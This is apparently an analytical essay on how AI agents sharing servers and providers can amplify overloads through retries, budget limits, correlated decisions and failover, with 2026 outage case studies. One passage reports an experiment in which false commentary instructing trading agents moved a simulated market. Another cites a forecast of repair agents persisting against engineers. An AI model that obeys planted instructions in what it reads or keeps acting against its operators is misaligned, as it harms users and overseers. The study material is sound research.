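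The stressed capacity is hard to measure on a server that is already stuck. Valse and Jannesari proved that, on an idealized server where every step misses the cache, the backlog drains only if new sessions arrive more slowly than the server could complete a normal mix of sessions without a cache. But a stuck server spends much of its time on young sessions, whose short texts take little compute to process. In the paper's workload, it therefore completes sessions faster than it could complete the normal mix, while longer sessions pile up. If an operator cuts demand to just below the observed completion rate, the server may stay stuck.

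The stressed capacity depends on software as well as hardware. In the retry example of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the server can avoid the failure without more computing power by answering original requests before retries.

### Budgets that damp the loop and budgets that feed it

An agent that runs low on budget has to do less, which can help others, unlike a trader's forced sale. Whether the help lasts depends on what happens to the unfinished task.

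Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task has ten steps and each step normally takes one unit of server work. A hundred tasks arrive each hour, and the server can do 1,200 units of work an hour, so it keeps up. Congestion then doubles the work per step to two units. Each agent may use at most 11 units per attempt, so it completes only five steps, using 10 units, because a sixth would exceed the limit.

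| What happens at the limit | Work per task | Work requested per hour | Tasks completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no limit | 20 | 2,000 | 60 |
| The agent stops for good | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The agent starts over once | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |

These figures apply as long as a step takes two units. If the agents stop for good, the work requested is below the server's 1,200 units and the congestion can clear. Later tasks then stay within their budgets, but the abandoned ones go unfinished. If every agent starts over with a fresh budget, the limit makes matters worse, because the server is as overloaded as it would be without one but completes nothing.

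Saving unfinished work avoids this waste. An agent that stops after five steps and resumes once the congestion ends needs only five more units, so the whole task takes 15.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from 2023 to 2026 and notes that overruns often follow from other failures, such as an agent repeating a tool call until it succeeds. It proposes a hard cap that limits the owner's bill even if the agent never stops by itself. The cap also protects a shared server if the cap covers all attempts at a task combined. If it resets at every restart, it limits the cost of each attempt but not the number of attempts.

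An agent may lose its work even when it has budget left. *HiveMind* (2026) points out that a capable agent can fail a task merely because the provider dropped one of its calls. In the paper's seven test scenarios, agents that did not coordinate their requests wasted an estimated $6.55 a day at the prices of Anthropic's Opus models. The sum is small, but the server does the wasted work when capacity is already short.

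### How far the analogy holds

An agent usually owns nothing that loses value when a server slows down, so the loss spiral has no direct counterpart in compute. The margin spiral can cause trouble on its own. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, speculators start without shares and the market still has two possible prices. So a shared server can have two states at the same demand, but without the especially strong effect that the two spirals produce together.

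In the table of counterparts, cached text belongs with the margin, because losing it raises the cost of an agent's next step. Huang and Liu note that the loss costs more the longer a session has run. Cached text is also the closest thing most agents have to an asset, but it doesn't fit the asset role in the spiral because nobody sells it.

Agents that pay for services themselves may become an exception. *AgentBank* (2026) describes agents with prepaid wallets or with tokens that earn interest. It proposes a bank that pools their money and keeps a reserve whose size is a policy choice. If a compute shortage raised prices and many agents withdrew money at once, a bank with a small reserve might have to sell investments quickly, which could set off an ordinary liquidity spiral.

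A trader must meet a margin call by a deadline, while a request can often wait in a queue. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple queue without retries drains if demand is below capacity and otherwise keeps growing. Once timeouts and retries are added, the queue can get stuck even at a load it could otherwise handle.

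Waiting can even free a server that is already stuck. Valse and Jannesari limited the number of sessions that could run at once, and the server recovered in nine out of nine runs without refusing a session or reducing demand. Each paused session waited roughly six to ten minutes on average. The formula for the loop gain still holds when agents wait, but patient agents have an a of zero or less. A loop can be dangerous only if something penalizes waiting, such as a timeout, the eviction of idle text from the cache, or an approaching deadline, which puts an agent in much the same position as a trader facing a margin call.

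The gain formula applies to both markets and compute because the response to scarcity uses up more of whatever is scarce. In a market, that is the ability to absorb sales, and a forced sale uses up more of it, just as a retry uses up more of a server's capacity. Scarcity can still seem to work in opposite directions, since it forces traders to supply more of the asset but makes agents demand more compute.

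However, the forces that end a spiral differ between markets and compute. When asset prices fall, anyone with money has an incentive to buy, as the quick rebound of August 2007 showed. If a provider charges a fixed price per token, long delays create no similar incentive to supply more capacity, though they may deter some users. Forced sales also end because a fund can sell only what it has. Retries have no such limit, and Huang and colleagues point out that no load is safe if clients can retry forever. Without a cap on retries, a loop in compute can therefore last longer than a similar loop in a market. If a provider raised its price during congestion, agents with fixed budgets would have to cut back, which would make the two cases more alike.

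Finally, an overloaded provider can refuse some requests in order to serve the rest, which is called load shedding. In a market, every seller needs a buyer. An exchange can halt trading, but the sellers still hold what they need to sell. In 1987 the Federal Reserve could not turn sellers away, so it encouraged lending to those who might buy. Because providers can shed load, the two-capacity condition is more useful in compute than in finance. Under that condition, a provider has to reduce demand below the stressed capacity, not just below the load it carried before.

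Huang and colleagues found that operators reduced load directly in more than half of the failures they studied. They also observed that operators who do not understand the loop have trouble judging how much load to cut, which prolongs the outage. Refusing requests works only if enough of the refused agents stop sending them for a while. If they retry at once, the provider's load hardly falls, and if they switch to another provider, the load moves there.

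## Why similar agents act at the same moment

A shared server or market can absorb many small adjustments if they arrive one after another, but not always if they arrive together. The loop gain doesn't account for this timing, because it is the number of agents multiplied by a typical response. Agents tend to act at the same moment when they have the same limits or when they reason in similar ways from the same information.

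### The same limit for everyone

Many banks and funds control risk using value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in twenty. A typical rule requires a firm's capital to cover its value at risk. When prices fall, the firm's capital shrinks and its estimated risk rises, as in the loss and margin spirals. The firm then has to sell, and so does every other firm under the same rule.

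*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) compares this with London's Millennium Bridge. A gust of wind sways the bridge slightly, the pedestrians all shift their weight to keep their balance, and their combined steps make it sway more. Nobody has agreed to walk in step, and the swaying continues after the wind drops.

The firms in the model are indifferent to risk, so any amplification must come from the rule. When firms have plenty of capital, they buy what others sell, and prices fluctuate less than the news alone would make them. When capital runs low, a lower price makes firms sell instead of buy, and prices fluctuate much more. Unrelated assets also start falling together, because the same firms hold them. In an earlier simulation, from Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (2004), prices were lower on average and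 more volatile with a value-at-risk rule than without one.

The 2013 model tracks only the total capital of all firms, so it assumes that they act alike. *When Micro Prudence Increases Macro Risk* (Corsi, Marmi and Lillo, 2016) lets the similarity vary. Each bank in the model picks m investments at random from the M available, so two banks have on average m/M of their portfolios in common, or a quarter if each picks five out of twenty. Holding more investments makes each bank safer, so the value-at-risk rule allows it to borrow more. If the risks of the investments are independent, a bank that holds four times as many can have twice the leverage.

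The banks keep their leverage constant. A bank with leverage λ that loses 1% on its assets therefore sells (λ − 1)% of them, as the fund in the earlier example did when it sold $9 of its $100. For the whole banking system, the loop gain is approximately

g = (λ − 1) / γ,

where γ measures liquidity. (With γ at 40, banks that sell 4% of their holdings lower the price by 0.1%.) At this liquidity, average leverage of 31 gives a gain of 0.75, and average leverage of 61 gives 1.5. Diversification that protects each bank can therefore make the market unstable. The overlap between portfolios affects this gain only through the extra leverage. But overlap also determines how closely the feedback ties different prices together, and if every bank holds every investment, the feedback moves all prices in step.

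Traders with different strategies can still sell at the same time. Llacay (2017) simulated a market in which some traders bet on an asset's underlying value and others on price patterns, all under a value-at-risk limit. Volatile cycles began when enough of them reached the limit.

A common limit can make agents sell at the same moment even if none of them borrows. Suppose 100 agents each sell one unit when the price of an asset falls below a limit, and each sale lowers the price by 0.02. A shock takes the price from 100 to 98.90. If every agent's limit is 99, all 100 sell and the price ends at 96.90.

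Now suppose the limits are 0.04 apart, at 99.00, 98.96, 98.92 and so on. Three agents have limits above 98.90, and their sales lower the price to 98.84. The fourth agent's limit is 98.88, so it sells too, which lowers the price to 98.82. The fifth agent's limit is 98.84, so it also sells, and the price falls to 98.80. The sixth agent's limit is exactly 98.80, so the price is not below it and the selling stops.

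| Price after the shock | All limits at 99 | Limits 0.04 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 98.90 | 100 sell, price ends at 96.90 | 5 sell, price ends at 98.80 |
| 98.00 | 100 sell, price ends at 96.00 | 50 sell, price ends at 97.00 |
| 97.00 | 100 sell, price ends at 95.00 | 100 sell, price ends at 95.00 |

With spaced limits, the loop gain is the effect of one sale (0.02) divided by the distance to the next limit (0.04), which is 0.5. The shock went 0.10 below the first limit, so the final drop below that limit is 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.20. If the limits were only 0.02 apart, the gain would be 1 and every agent would sell.

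The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of spacing the limits, because the spaced limits are also looser, with an average of 97.02. If all 100 agents had that limit, none would sell after a shock to 98.90 or even 97.03, but all would sell at once after a shock to 97.00. Spacing the limits removes the point at which a slightly larger shock has a much larger effect, but it does not prevent sales in a severe fall.

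Agents that use the same server can also share a threshold. If they all run software that abandons a call after ten seconds, a slowdown from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds makes all their calls fail together, even though the extra delay barely matters in itself.

### Similar models

Agents with different limits may still act at the same time if they draw the same conclusions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly language models trade. It splits each agent's order into two parts. One part is proportional to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, so it normally pushes the price toward that value. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

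Let σ² be the variance of this remainder for a single agent and ρ the average correlation between the remainders of two agents. Across N agents, the average remainder then has the variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, because independent quirks cancel out. The second term does not depend on N, so adding more agents cannot reduce the variance below it.

To estimate this floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 invented market situations that differed in the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per situation, removed the part that the price gap explained, and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. The floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the formula, the average of a hundred such agents would have almost fifty times the variance of the average of a hundred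 independent ones.

The correlation rose with capability, as measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning and by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Two strong models from rival companies were more alike than two weak models from one company. On this evidence, a customer who buys from several leading providers gains less independence than the number of providers suggests.

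The size of the effect is uncertain for three reasons. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they contain less independent evidence than a standard significance test assumes. Averaging five answers removes some of each model's randomness and makes the models look more alike than they would in single decisions. Finally, the researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that both react sensibly to a trend count as correlated, and part of the floor may be shared good judgment.

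Similarity does no harm as long as the shared reasoning is right, as a second experiment by Ross and colleagues illustrates. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each run combined copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. All three models tested brought the price closer to the true value, and the gap between the two shrank steadily as the copies' share of the market grew. The gap was smallest with the model that traded on it most aggressively.

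Then the researchers gave every agent the same market commentary in every round. All eight comments contained the false claim that the displayed estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high, along with an instruction to trade on a lower figure. In markets with no random traders left, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so.

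The agents more or less followed the commentary, so the experiment is good evidence that one false source can move a whole market if every agent reads it, but weaker evidence that models herd without being prompted. Each market also contained only one model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have resisted better. Ross and colleagues expect that it would not, because the comments reach every agent whichever model it runs on. They also point out that agents that start with equal cash and holdings run out of one or the other at about the same time, so they change course together even if their models differ.

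### Competing for capacity nobody can see

Traders can at least watch the price, but an agent about to send a request to a shared server often cannot see how much capacity is left, and it cannot know what other agents will do in the same second.

Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. Everyone decides independently whether to go. A forecast will be wrong if everyone believes it, because they will all go if it predicts an empty bar and all stay home if it predicts a crowd. The minority game is a simpler version, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. In both games, players do badly if they all reason the same way.

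The damage depends on how much total demand swings. If each of N agents requests access with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, then according to Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This is the formula of Ross and colleagues again, for a total instead of an average. A hundred agents that each send a request half of the time produce 50 requests on average. If the server has room for 60, independent agents overload it in about 2% of rounds. With a correlation of only 0.1, they overload it in roughly a quarter of rounds, although average demand is the same. (These percentages assume that total demand follows a bell curve.)

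In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received the recent attendance figures as a string of digits and predicted the next figure, which a program turned into a probability of requesting access. Johnson compared five populations, from identical agents that flip weighted coins to mixed models that learn from their results and join groups of like-minded agents.

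When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least often. With room for more than half, the most sophisticated populations did best and hardly ever overloaded it. The crossover was also near one half in populations of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on the ratio of capacity to population.

The simplest population is an odd baseline, though. Its agents request access with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so their average demand equals the capacity exactly. Setting that probability requires knowing both numbers, which are supposed to be hidden. The model-based agents also benefit from C, because the program uses it to convert their predictions into probabilities, but nothing makes their average demand match the capacity. In the most elaborate population,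 average demand stayed at around three or four even when the capacity was higher.

That may be enough to produce the crossover. Suppose seven agents use no model and each decides whether to request access by tossing a fair coin. Average demand is then 3.5 regardless of capacity, and the chance of an overload in any round is easy to calculate.

| Room for | Overload if each agent requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
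|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-flipping agents have no learning, diversity or groups, and they do worse up to a capacity of three and better from four onward. At a capacity of one, their 94% is close to the 91.5% that Johnson reports for the most elaborate population. At high capacities, they avoid overload simply by leaving places empty. The crossover is poor evidence about sophistication because it could arise with any agents whose demand stays near half the population when capacity changes.

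Mori and Johnson used much larger models and told them the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies overloaded it in 53.8%, and agents that toss a fair coin would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that size may not explain the gap between the two groups, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents.

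How often the agents overloaded the resource depended heavily on their personalities. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, agents told to follow trends in 81%, and optimists in 89%. If each agent requested access at random with probability C/N, here 1/3, the rate would be 26%. Yet the decisions of agents in the same run were almost uncorrelated. Agents can act at the same moment without any coordination if each acts nearly all the time, and the optimists overloaded the resource mostly because each asked too often. Three independent agents that each request access 80% of the time would overload it in about 90% of rounds.

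The agents also had a reason to request access often. They were told to win as many rounds as possible, and an agent won by requesting access when there was room or by holding back when there was not. When three agents choose at random and there is room for one, they win most often if each requests access half of the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. With four agents and room for two, requesting half of the time is also best for winning, but it matches average demand to capacity, so the goal cannot explain the 72.5% figure.

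Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) asked in *Crowded at the Frontier* what a better model is worth when competitors use it too. Eleven agents played the minority game, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents saw which side had won each of the last three rounds. They scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Suppose the agents with the smaller model lean slightly to one side and choose it with probability ½ + ε. An agent with the stronger model detects this and chooses the opposite side with probability q. If f is the share of agents with the stronger model, the two groups' pulls balance when 2ε(1 − f) equals (2q − 1)f, which gives a critical share of

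f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Below this share, the stronger agents usually end up in the minority and win. Above it, they form the majority if they all follow the same rule, but they could keep an advantage by splitting between the two sides.

| Agents with the stronger model | Measured advantage per round | Prediction if they all follow one rule | Prediction if they divide up as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
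| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula gives for the estimated ε of 0.039 and q of 0.737. At a share of 0.55, it was a clear loss. In the mixed groups, the correlation between agents with the stronger model was 0.22 to 0.25, while the other agents were practically independent of one another.

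This was a small pilot, with one to three runs per setting, and the advantage of a single strong agent is within the margin of error. The loss at six agents is less informative than it looks, because six out of eleven are a majority and would lose under any shared rule, even one that ignored the crowd. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that capable agents will spread out after seeing a few rounds of results. Further evidence comes from populations made up entirely of one model, where the variance of the vote was 2.6 times that of fair coin flips with the stronger model and equal to it with the weaker one.

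### When diversity helps

The studies seem to contradict one another on the value of diversity. In Johnson's experiment, mixing models and letting them learn increased overload when capacity was scarce and reduced it when capacity was plentiful. Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies were at least as similar as models from the same company. But *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing models helped a great deal.

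Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen models and about 300 people to name things such as any city or any color. In one version, players earned a reward only if their answer differed from another player's. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 8% for two different models and 4% for two people. The models' written reasoning usually included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but copies of one model often picked the same obscure thing.

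Different sources of similarity explain much of the disagreement. In this game, the players had no common information except the question, so their agreement came from the models, and using different models removed most of it. In the trading experiments, all agents saw the same figures, and strong models interpreted them in similar ways. Mixing models offers little protection there, and perhaps none when the agents share a false source or the same limits.

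The weakness may also be fading, at least between two players. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told thirteen models that each was playing against a copy of itself. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several smaller models came close to the worst possible result, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better. The researchers did not test these two models in teams because of the cost. Most of the smaller models did worse in teams than players who choose independently would, especially with three options instead of two.

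The value of diversity also depends on average demand, because independent decisions make total demand steadier without lowering its average. In the earlier example, a hundred agents made 50 requests on average, and independence helped because the server could handle 60. If it can handle only 40, independent agents overload it in about 97% of rounds. Agents with a correlation of 0.1 overload it in roughly 72%, because their total demand varies more and so stays within the limit more often. When the correlated agents do overload the server, the excess tends to be larger.

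This may explain why Johnson found that letting agents form groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce but increased it when capacity was plentiful. Johnson attributes the first effect to small groups preventing larger herds, but both effects would follow if groups simply made demand swing more. Under either explanation, agents that request more than the resource can supply need to make requests less often, and using a mixture of models will not make them do so.

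When independence matters, randomizing choices can provide it without a second model. Ballestero and colleagues had the models list up to a hundred answers and then choose one at random, which reduced agreement between copies to 12%. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to use as it liked. The correlation between the stronger agents fell in two of three settings, but they did not regain their advantage, and their choices followed the number only slightly more often than chance. A program that makes the random choice itself would be more reliable, but it would still have to randomize at the right rate. According to Chong and colleagues, that rate rises with the share of similar agents, which no single agent can observe.

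All the games about scarce capacity reset each round, so an overload in one round doesn't affect capacity in the next. On a real server, a simultaneous burst can reduce later capacity by pushing the number of sessions past the tipping point. Agents whose calls failed also retry, and those with the same waiting time retry together.

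## Retries and switching between providers

When an API call fails, an agent's program usually retries it or sends it to another provider. Both responses are reasonable, since many faults are brief and other providers are usually working, but they can also prolong or spread an overload.

### How a retry storm works

In a retry storm, repeated requests keep a server overloaded. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a small one. Their server can answer 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5, so it keeps up. A client that gets no reply within nine seconds sends the request again, up to three times. Then a burst raises arrivals to 20 per second for 200 seconds.

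During the burst, the queue grows by about ten requests per second. Within roughly nine seconds it holds 90 requests, so a new request waits nine seconds. Its sender gives up around the time the answer is due and puts a copy at the back of the queue. The copies make the queue longer, so more senders give up and add copies. If every attempt times out, each request joins the queue four times. After the burst, 9.5 new requests per second can still produce up to 38 arrivals per second, almost four times what the server can answer. In the simulation, the queue had not emptied 600 seconds after the burst ended.

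The server keeps working at full speed, but by the time it reaches a request, the sender has usually stopped waiting. Goodput, the rate of work completed in time to be useful, therefore falls almost to zero.

The wasted answers matter more than the number of retries. If the server could refuse excess requests immediately and without using any capacity, it would still complete 10 useful requests per second. Only 9.5 new ones would arrive each second, so the backlog would clear however often the refused clients tried again. An agent that retries after a quick refusal, such as error 429, therefore does less harm than one that retries after a timeout, provided that refusing requests uses little of the server's capacity.

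Alvaro and colleagues found that their server recovered quickly once they limited new requests to 8 per second. The expected recovery time also rose sharply when the queue had room for more than about 75 requests. A server that answers 10 requests per second takes nine seconds to clear 90, so requests in a much shorter queue rarely wait long enough to time out.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues built a similar model, in which the server can answer 35 requests per time step and receives 30. Clients repeat an unanswered request every four steps. A small burst caused a brief disturbance, while a larger one left a backlog that kept growing. The clients never stop retrying, but the researchers note that limiting retries would not remove the danger. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff), though this also delays requests that would have succeeded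 sooner.

### Metastable failures before AI agents

Huang and colleagues explain that *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, by Bronson and colleagues, distinguishes two states of a working system. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from temporary overloads by itself. In a vulnerable state, the system can handle its load, but a temporary overload can turn into a metastable failure, defined as a permanent overload with very low goodput. By these definitions, Alvaro and colleagues' server is already vulnerable before the burst arrives.

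Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21, a few of which they consider uncertain. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. The failures most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable failures.

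These incidents took place in 2021 or earlier, before AI agents were common, so retry storms can happen without agents. The study is less useful for estimating how often such failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages and often omit the details needed to identify a loop.

### Retries at several layers

A call often passes through several programs, each with its own retry rule. An agent's program may attempt a step three times, the library that contacts the API may make three attempts each time, and a gateway at the provider may try the model server three times for each of those. If every attempt fails, one step results in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the model server.

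The layers multiply the load this much only when nearly every call fails. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the three layers send an average of (1 − p²⁷)/(1 − p) calls.

| Attempts that fail | Average calls with one layer of three attempts | Average calls with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 23.8 |
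| 100% | 3 | 27 |

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, describe a service that fails half of its requests while two layers above it retry. They write that it may receive about nine times its normal traffic, but that would be true only if every attempt failed. At a failure rate of 50%, a request needs two attempts on average, however many the layers allow. A mild fault is therefore fairly harmless at first, but the added load can raise the failure rate and cause more retries.

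Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services, each with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second and a normal load of 500. In the worst scenario, 60% of requests failed at three of the five services. The success rate was 55.4% without retries and 41.5% with three retries per service, each after a longer, partly random wait. They attribute the drop to retries taking up places in the queues that new requests needed. But the load peaked at only 1.34 times normal, or about 670 requests per second, well below capacity. The queues had no clear reason to fill, so the result is only weak evidence that retries do more harm than good.

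A survey of 200 popular Python projects found 113 retry settings in use, spread over 23 projects. About 31% of the settings retried without any delay. Among those that stated a limit, 44% allowed more than five retries. Only one of the 113 randomized its delay, so clients whose calls fail together will often retry together. The percentages are rough because a single project supplied 23 of the settings.

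### What agents add

When a request fails, an ordinary program repeats it, but an AI agent can read the error message and respond differently, for example by rephrasing a search, trying another tool, writing a workaround or starting a new subtask.

Suppose a search service is down and an agent's model tries four differently worded queries before giving up. If the agent's software library sends each query three times, the search service receives 12 calls instead of one. The agent also makes three more model calls than usual, so a fault in the search service adds work for the inference server.

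A rephrased query also looks like a new request, so the library's retry limit does not cover it, and a server that answers original requests before retries cannot recognize it as a retry. But a model may infer from the error message that the service is down and turn to another part of the task, which a fixed retry rule cannot do. Replanning can therefore increase or reduce the load. To measure its effect, a provider could compare tool calls per task during an outage with those on a normal day, excluding the library's automatic retries.

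An agent can't replan when its model's own API fails, because no model is available to read the error. The agent's program then follows its fixed rules. So replanning mostly threatens search engines, databases and other tools, while a retry storm on an inference server is more likely to come from ordinary retry code.

Agents that repair systems could also worsen failures. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability specialist, expects companies to let agents respond first when something breaks. Hochstein predicts that the agents will often succeed, but that one day their failed repairs will make a complex incident worse, and engineers may have to fight agents that keep attempting repairs. This forecast does not rest on data.

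### Moving the load to other providers

Whether other providers can absorb a failed provider's load depends on how much spare capacity they have. Suppose N equal providers all run at utilization u, the share of their capacity in use. If one fails and its load spreads evenly over the others, each of them carries

u × N / (N − 1).

This exceeds their capacity when u is greater than (N − 1)/N.

| Providers | Highest utilization at which the others can take over | Load on each remaining provider if all ran at 80% |
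|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 160% |
| 3 | 67% | 120% |
| 4 | 75% | 107% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% |

If four providers are each running at 80% of capacity and one fails, spreading its traffic evenly across the other three would raise each to about 107%. If the overload then makes one of those three fail completely, the load on each of the last two would rise to 160% of capacity.

If the three providers can reject the excess requests using few resources and keep working at full capacity, switching raises the share of requests served from 75% to about 94%. But even a small excess can set off retries or reduce capacity, which turns a 7% overload into a much larger one.

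Often only some of the customers switch. If a share s of the failed provider's load moves, the others become overloaded when

s > (N − 1)(1 − u) / u.

If one of four equal-sized providers fails while all are running at 80% of capacity, the other three can absorb at most 75% of its load. At 90% of capacity, they can absorb only a third. Customers who wait for their usual provider to recover therefore leave room for customers who can't wait.

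Real providers also differ in size. Suppose one has a capacity of 60 units, two others have 20 each, and all run at 70%. If the large one fails, 42 units of load must be moved, but the others have room for only 12. If a small one fails, its 14 units fit as long as at least 8 go to the large provider, because the other small one has room for only 6.

These calculations treat a redirected request like any other, but for agents it usually takes more computation because the new provider has none of the session's earlier text in its cache. For the median coding step that Zhu and colleagues logged, the new provider would have to process about 137 times as much text on the first call as the old one would. Later calls need much less processing, so the extra work comes mostly in the first minutes after a failure.

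Quotas limit this rush. Anthropic's standard input cap for Claude Opus 5.5 allows only about 17 such first calls a minute, so a company with 500 active sessions would need about half an hour to move them all. This protects the backup provider, but many of the company's agents receive error 429 in the meantime and may retry or switch to a third provider.

The error can also be misleading. During an outage on 2 June 2026, requests from Codex received error 429 although the customers had not exceeded their limits. OpenAI (2026) explains that an internal service had repeatedly opened connections to a shared component and used up capacity there. The rate-limit checker also malfunctioned and treated valid requests as excessive. An agent that got this error could not tell whether to wait for its allowance to refill or switch to another provider.

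Agents can also overload providers by switching back and forth between them. Suppose two providers can carry 100 units of load each, and the first carries 80 while the second carries 60. Agents notice that the second is faster and start switching to it. If they move 10 units, the loads are equal. If they move 30, the first has 50 and the second has 90, so the gap has grown from 20 units to 40. If the agents overreact in the same proportion again, they move 60 units back and the first provider has 110, which is over its limit. The loads settle only if the agents together move less than the gap in each round. No agent can tell whether they will without knowing what the others are doing, but the loads are more likely to settle if agents switch more slowly and partly at random.

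### Outages at Amazon and GitHub

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), which is mainly about a later incident, mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. That explains how the outage started, but not whether an overload continued after the original fault was gone, as in a metastable failure.

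Huang and colleagues include the AWS outage of December 2021 among their 21 cases. A hidden bug caused a burst of load when Amazon expanded a system, and retries then sustained the overload. The outage lasted 9.3 hours, and engineers ended it by cutting and redistributing the load.

GitHub, a platform where developers store and test code, described several such problems in its availability report for August 2026 (GitHub, 2026). On 6 August, a routine software update briefly reduced capacity at one site of GitHub Actions, the service that runs developers' automated jobs. Traffic moved to the other sites, which were already close to their limits, and errors spread across several of them.

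Engineers reversed the update, added capacity and limited incoming work over roughly the next two hours. As the main services recovered, a bug slowed the recovery. It assigned canceled jobs to the machines that run jobs, and the machines kept retrying them instead of taking valid ones. GitHub calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog". The backlog cleared only after engineers corrected the bug, and the whole incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. The later part fits the definition of a metastable failure fairly well, since GitHub had already reversed the update that started the trouble. The retries added load, but they did most of their damage by tying up machines, which reduced capacity.

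On 17 August, traffic at one GitHub data center reached a new peak and a critical component failed to scale up. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), some parts of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, recovered later in the day than most services. Errors in those parts had started a retry loop in client software, and GitHub had to control the loop before it could safely restore traffic. Pulsetic's copy of the status log, *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026), identifies the client as VS Code, a widely used code editor.

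In the monthly report, GitHub adds that recovery was broad and immediate once engineers blocked the requests that caused the retries and took the saturated load balancers (the machines that distribute traffic) out of service. Engineers took these two steps together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The initial overload would probably have happened even if no client had retried, but the retries prolonged the Copilot part of it. GitHub gives no figure for the extra requests, so the loop gain is unknown.

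Neither incident shows an AI model making matters worse by replanning. In both cases, ordinary software repeated requests or jobs because of a bug.

Ten days later, on 27 August, switching worked as intended. A fault at an outside provider serving Kimi K3, one of Copilot's models, caused more than half of the requests to that model to fail at the peak. Customers who let Copilot choose the model automatically noticed nothing, because Copilot sent their requests to other models. GitHub reported no trouble at those models. The load of a single model can be small compared with the spare capacity of all the others, so this success is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading provider failed.

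### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all began to fail within about 80 minutes of each other. Most of the times and causes below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the time of Grok's recovery.

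| Service | Problems began (UTC) | Recovery (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | about 14:43 | First fix at about 15:17, then further errors | A routing error |

Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no confirmation from Google.

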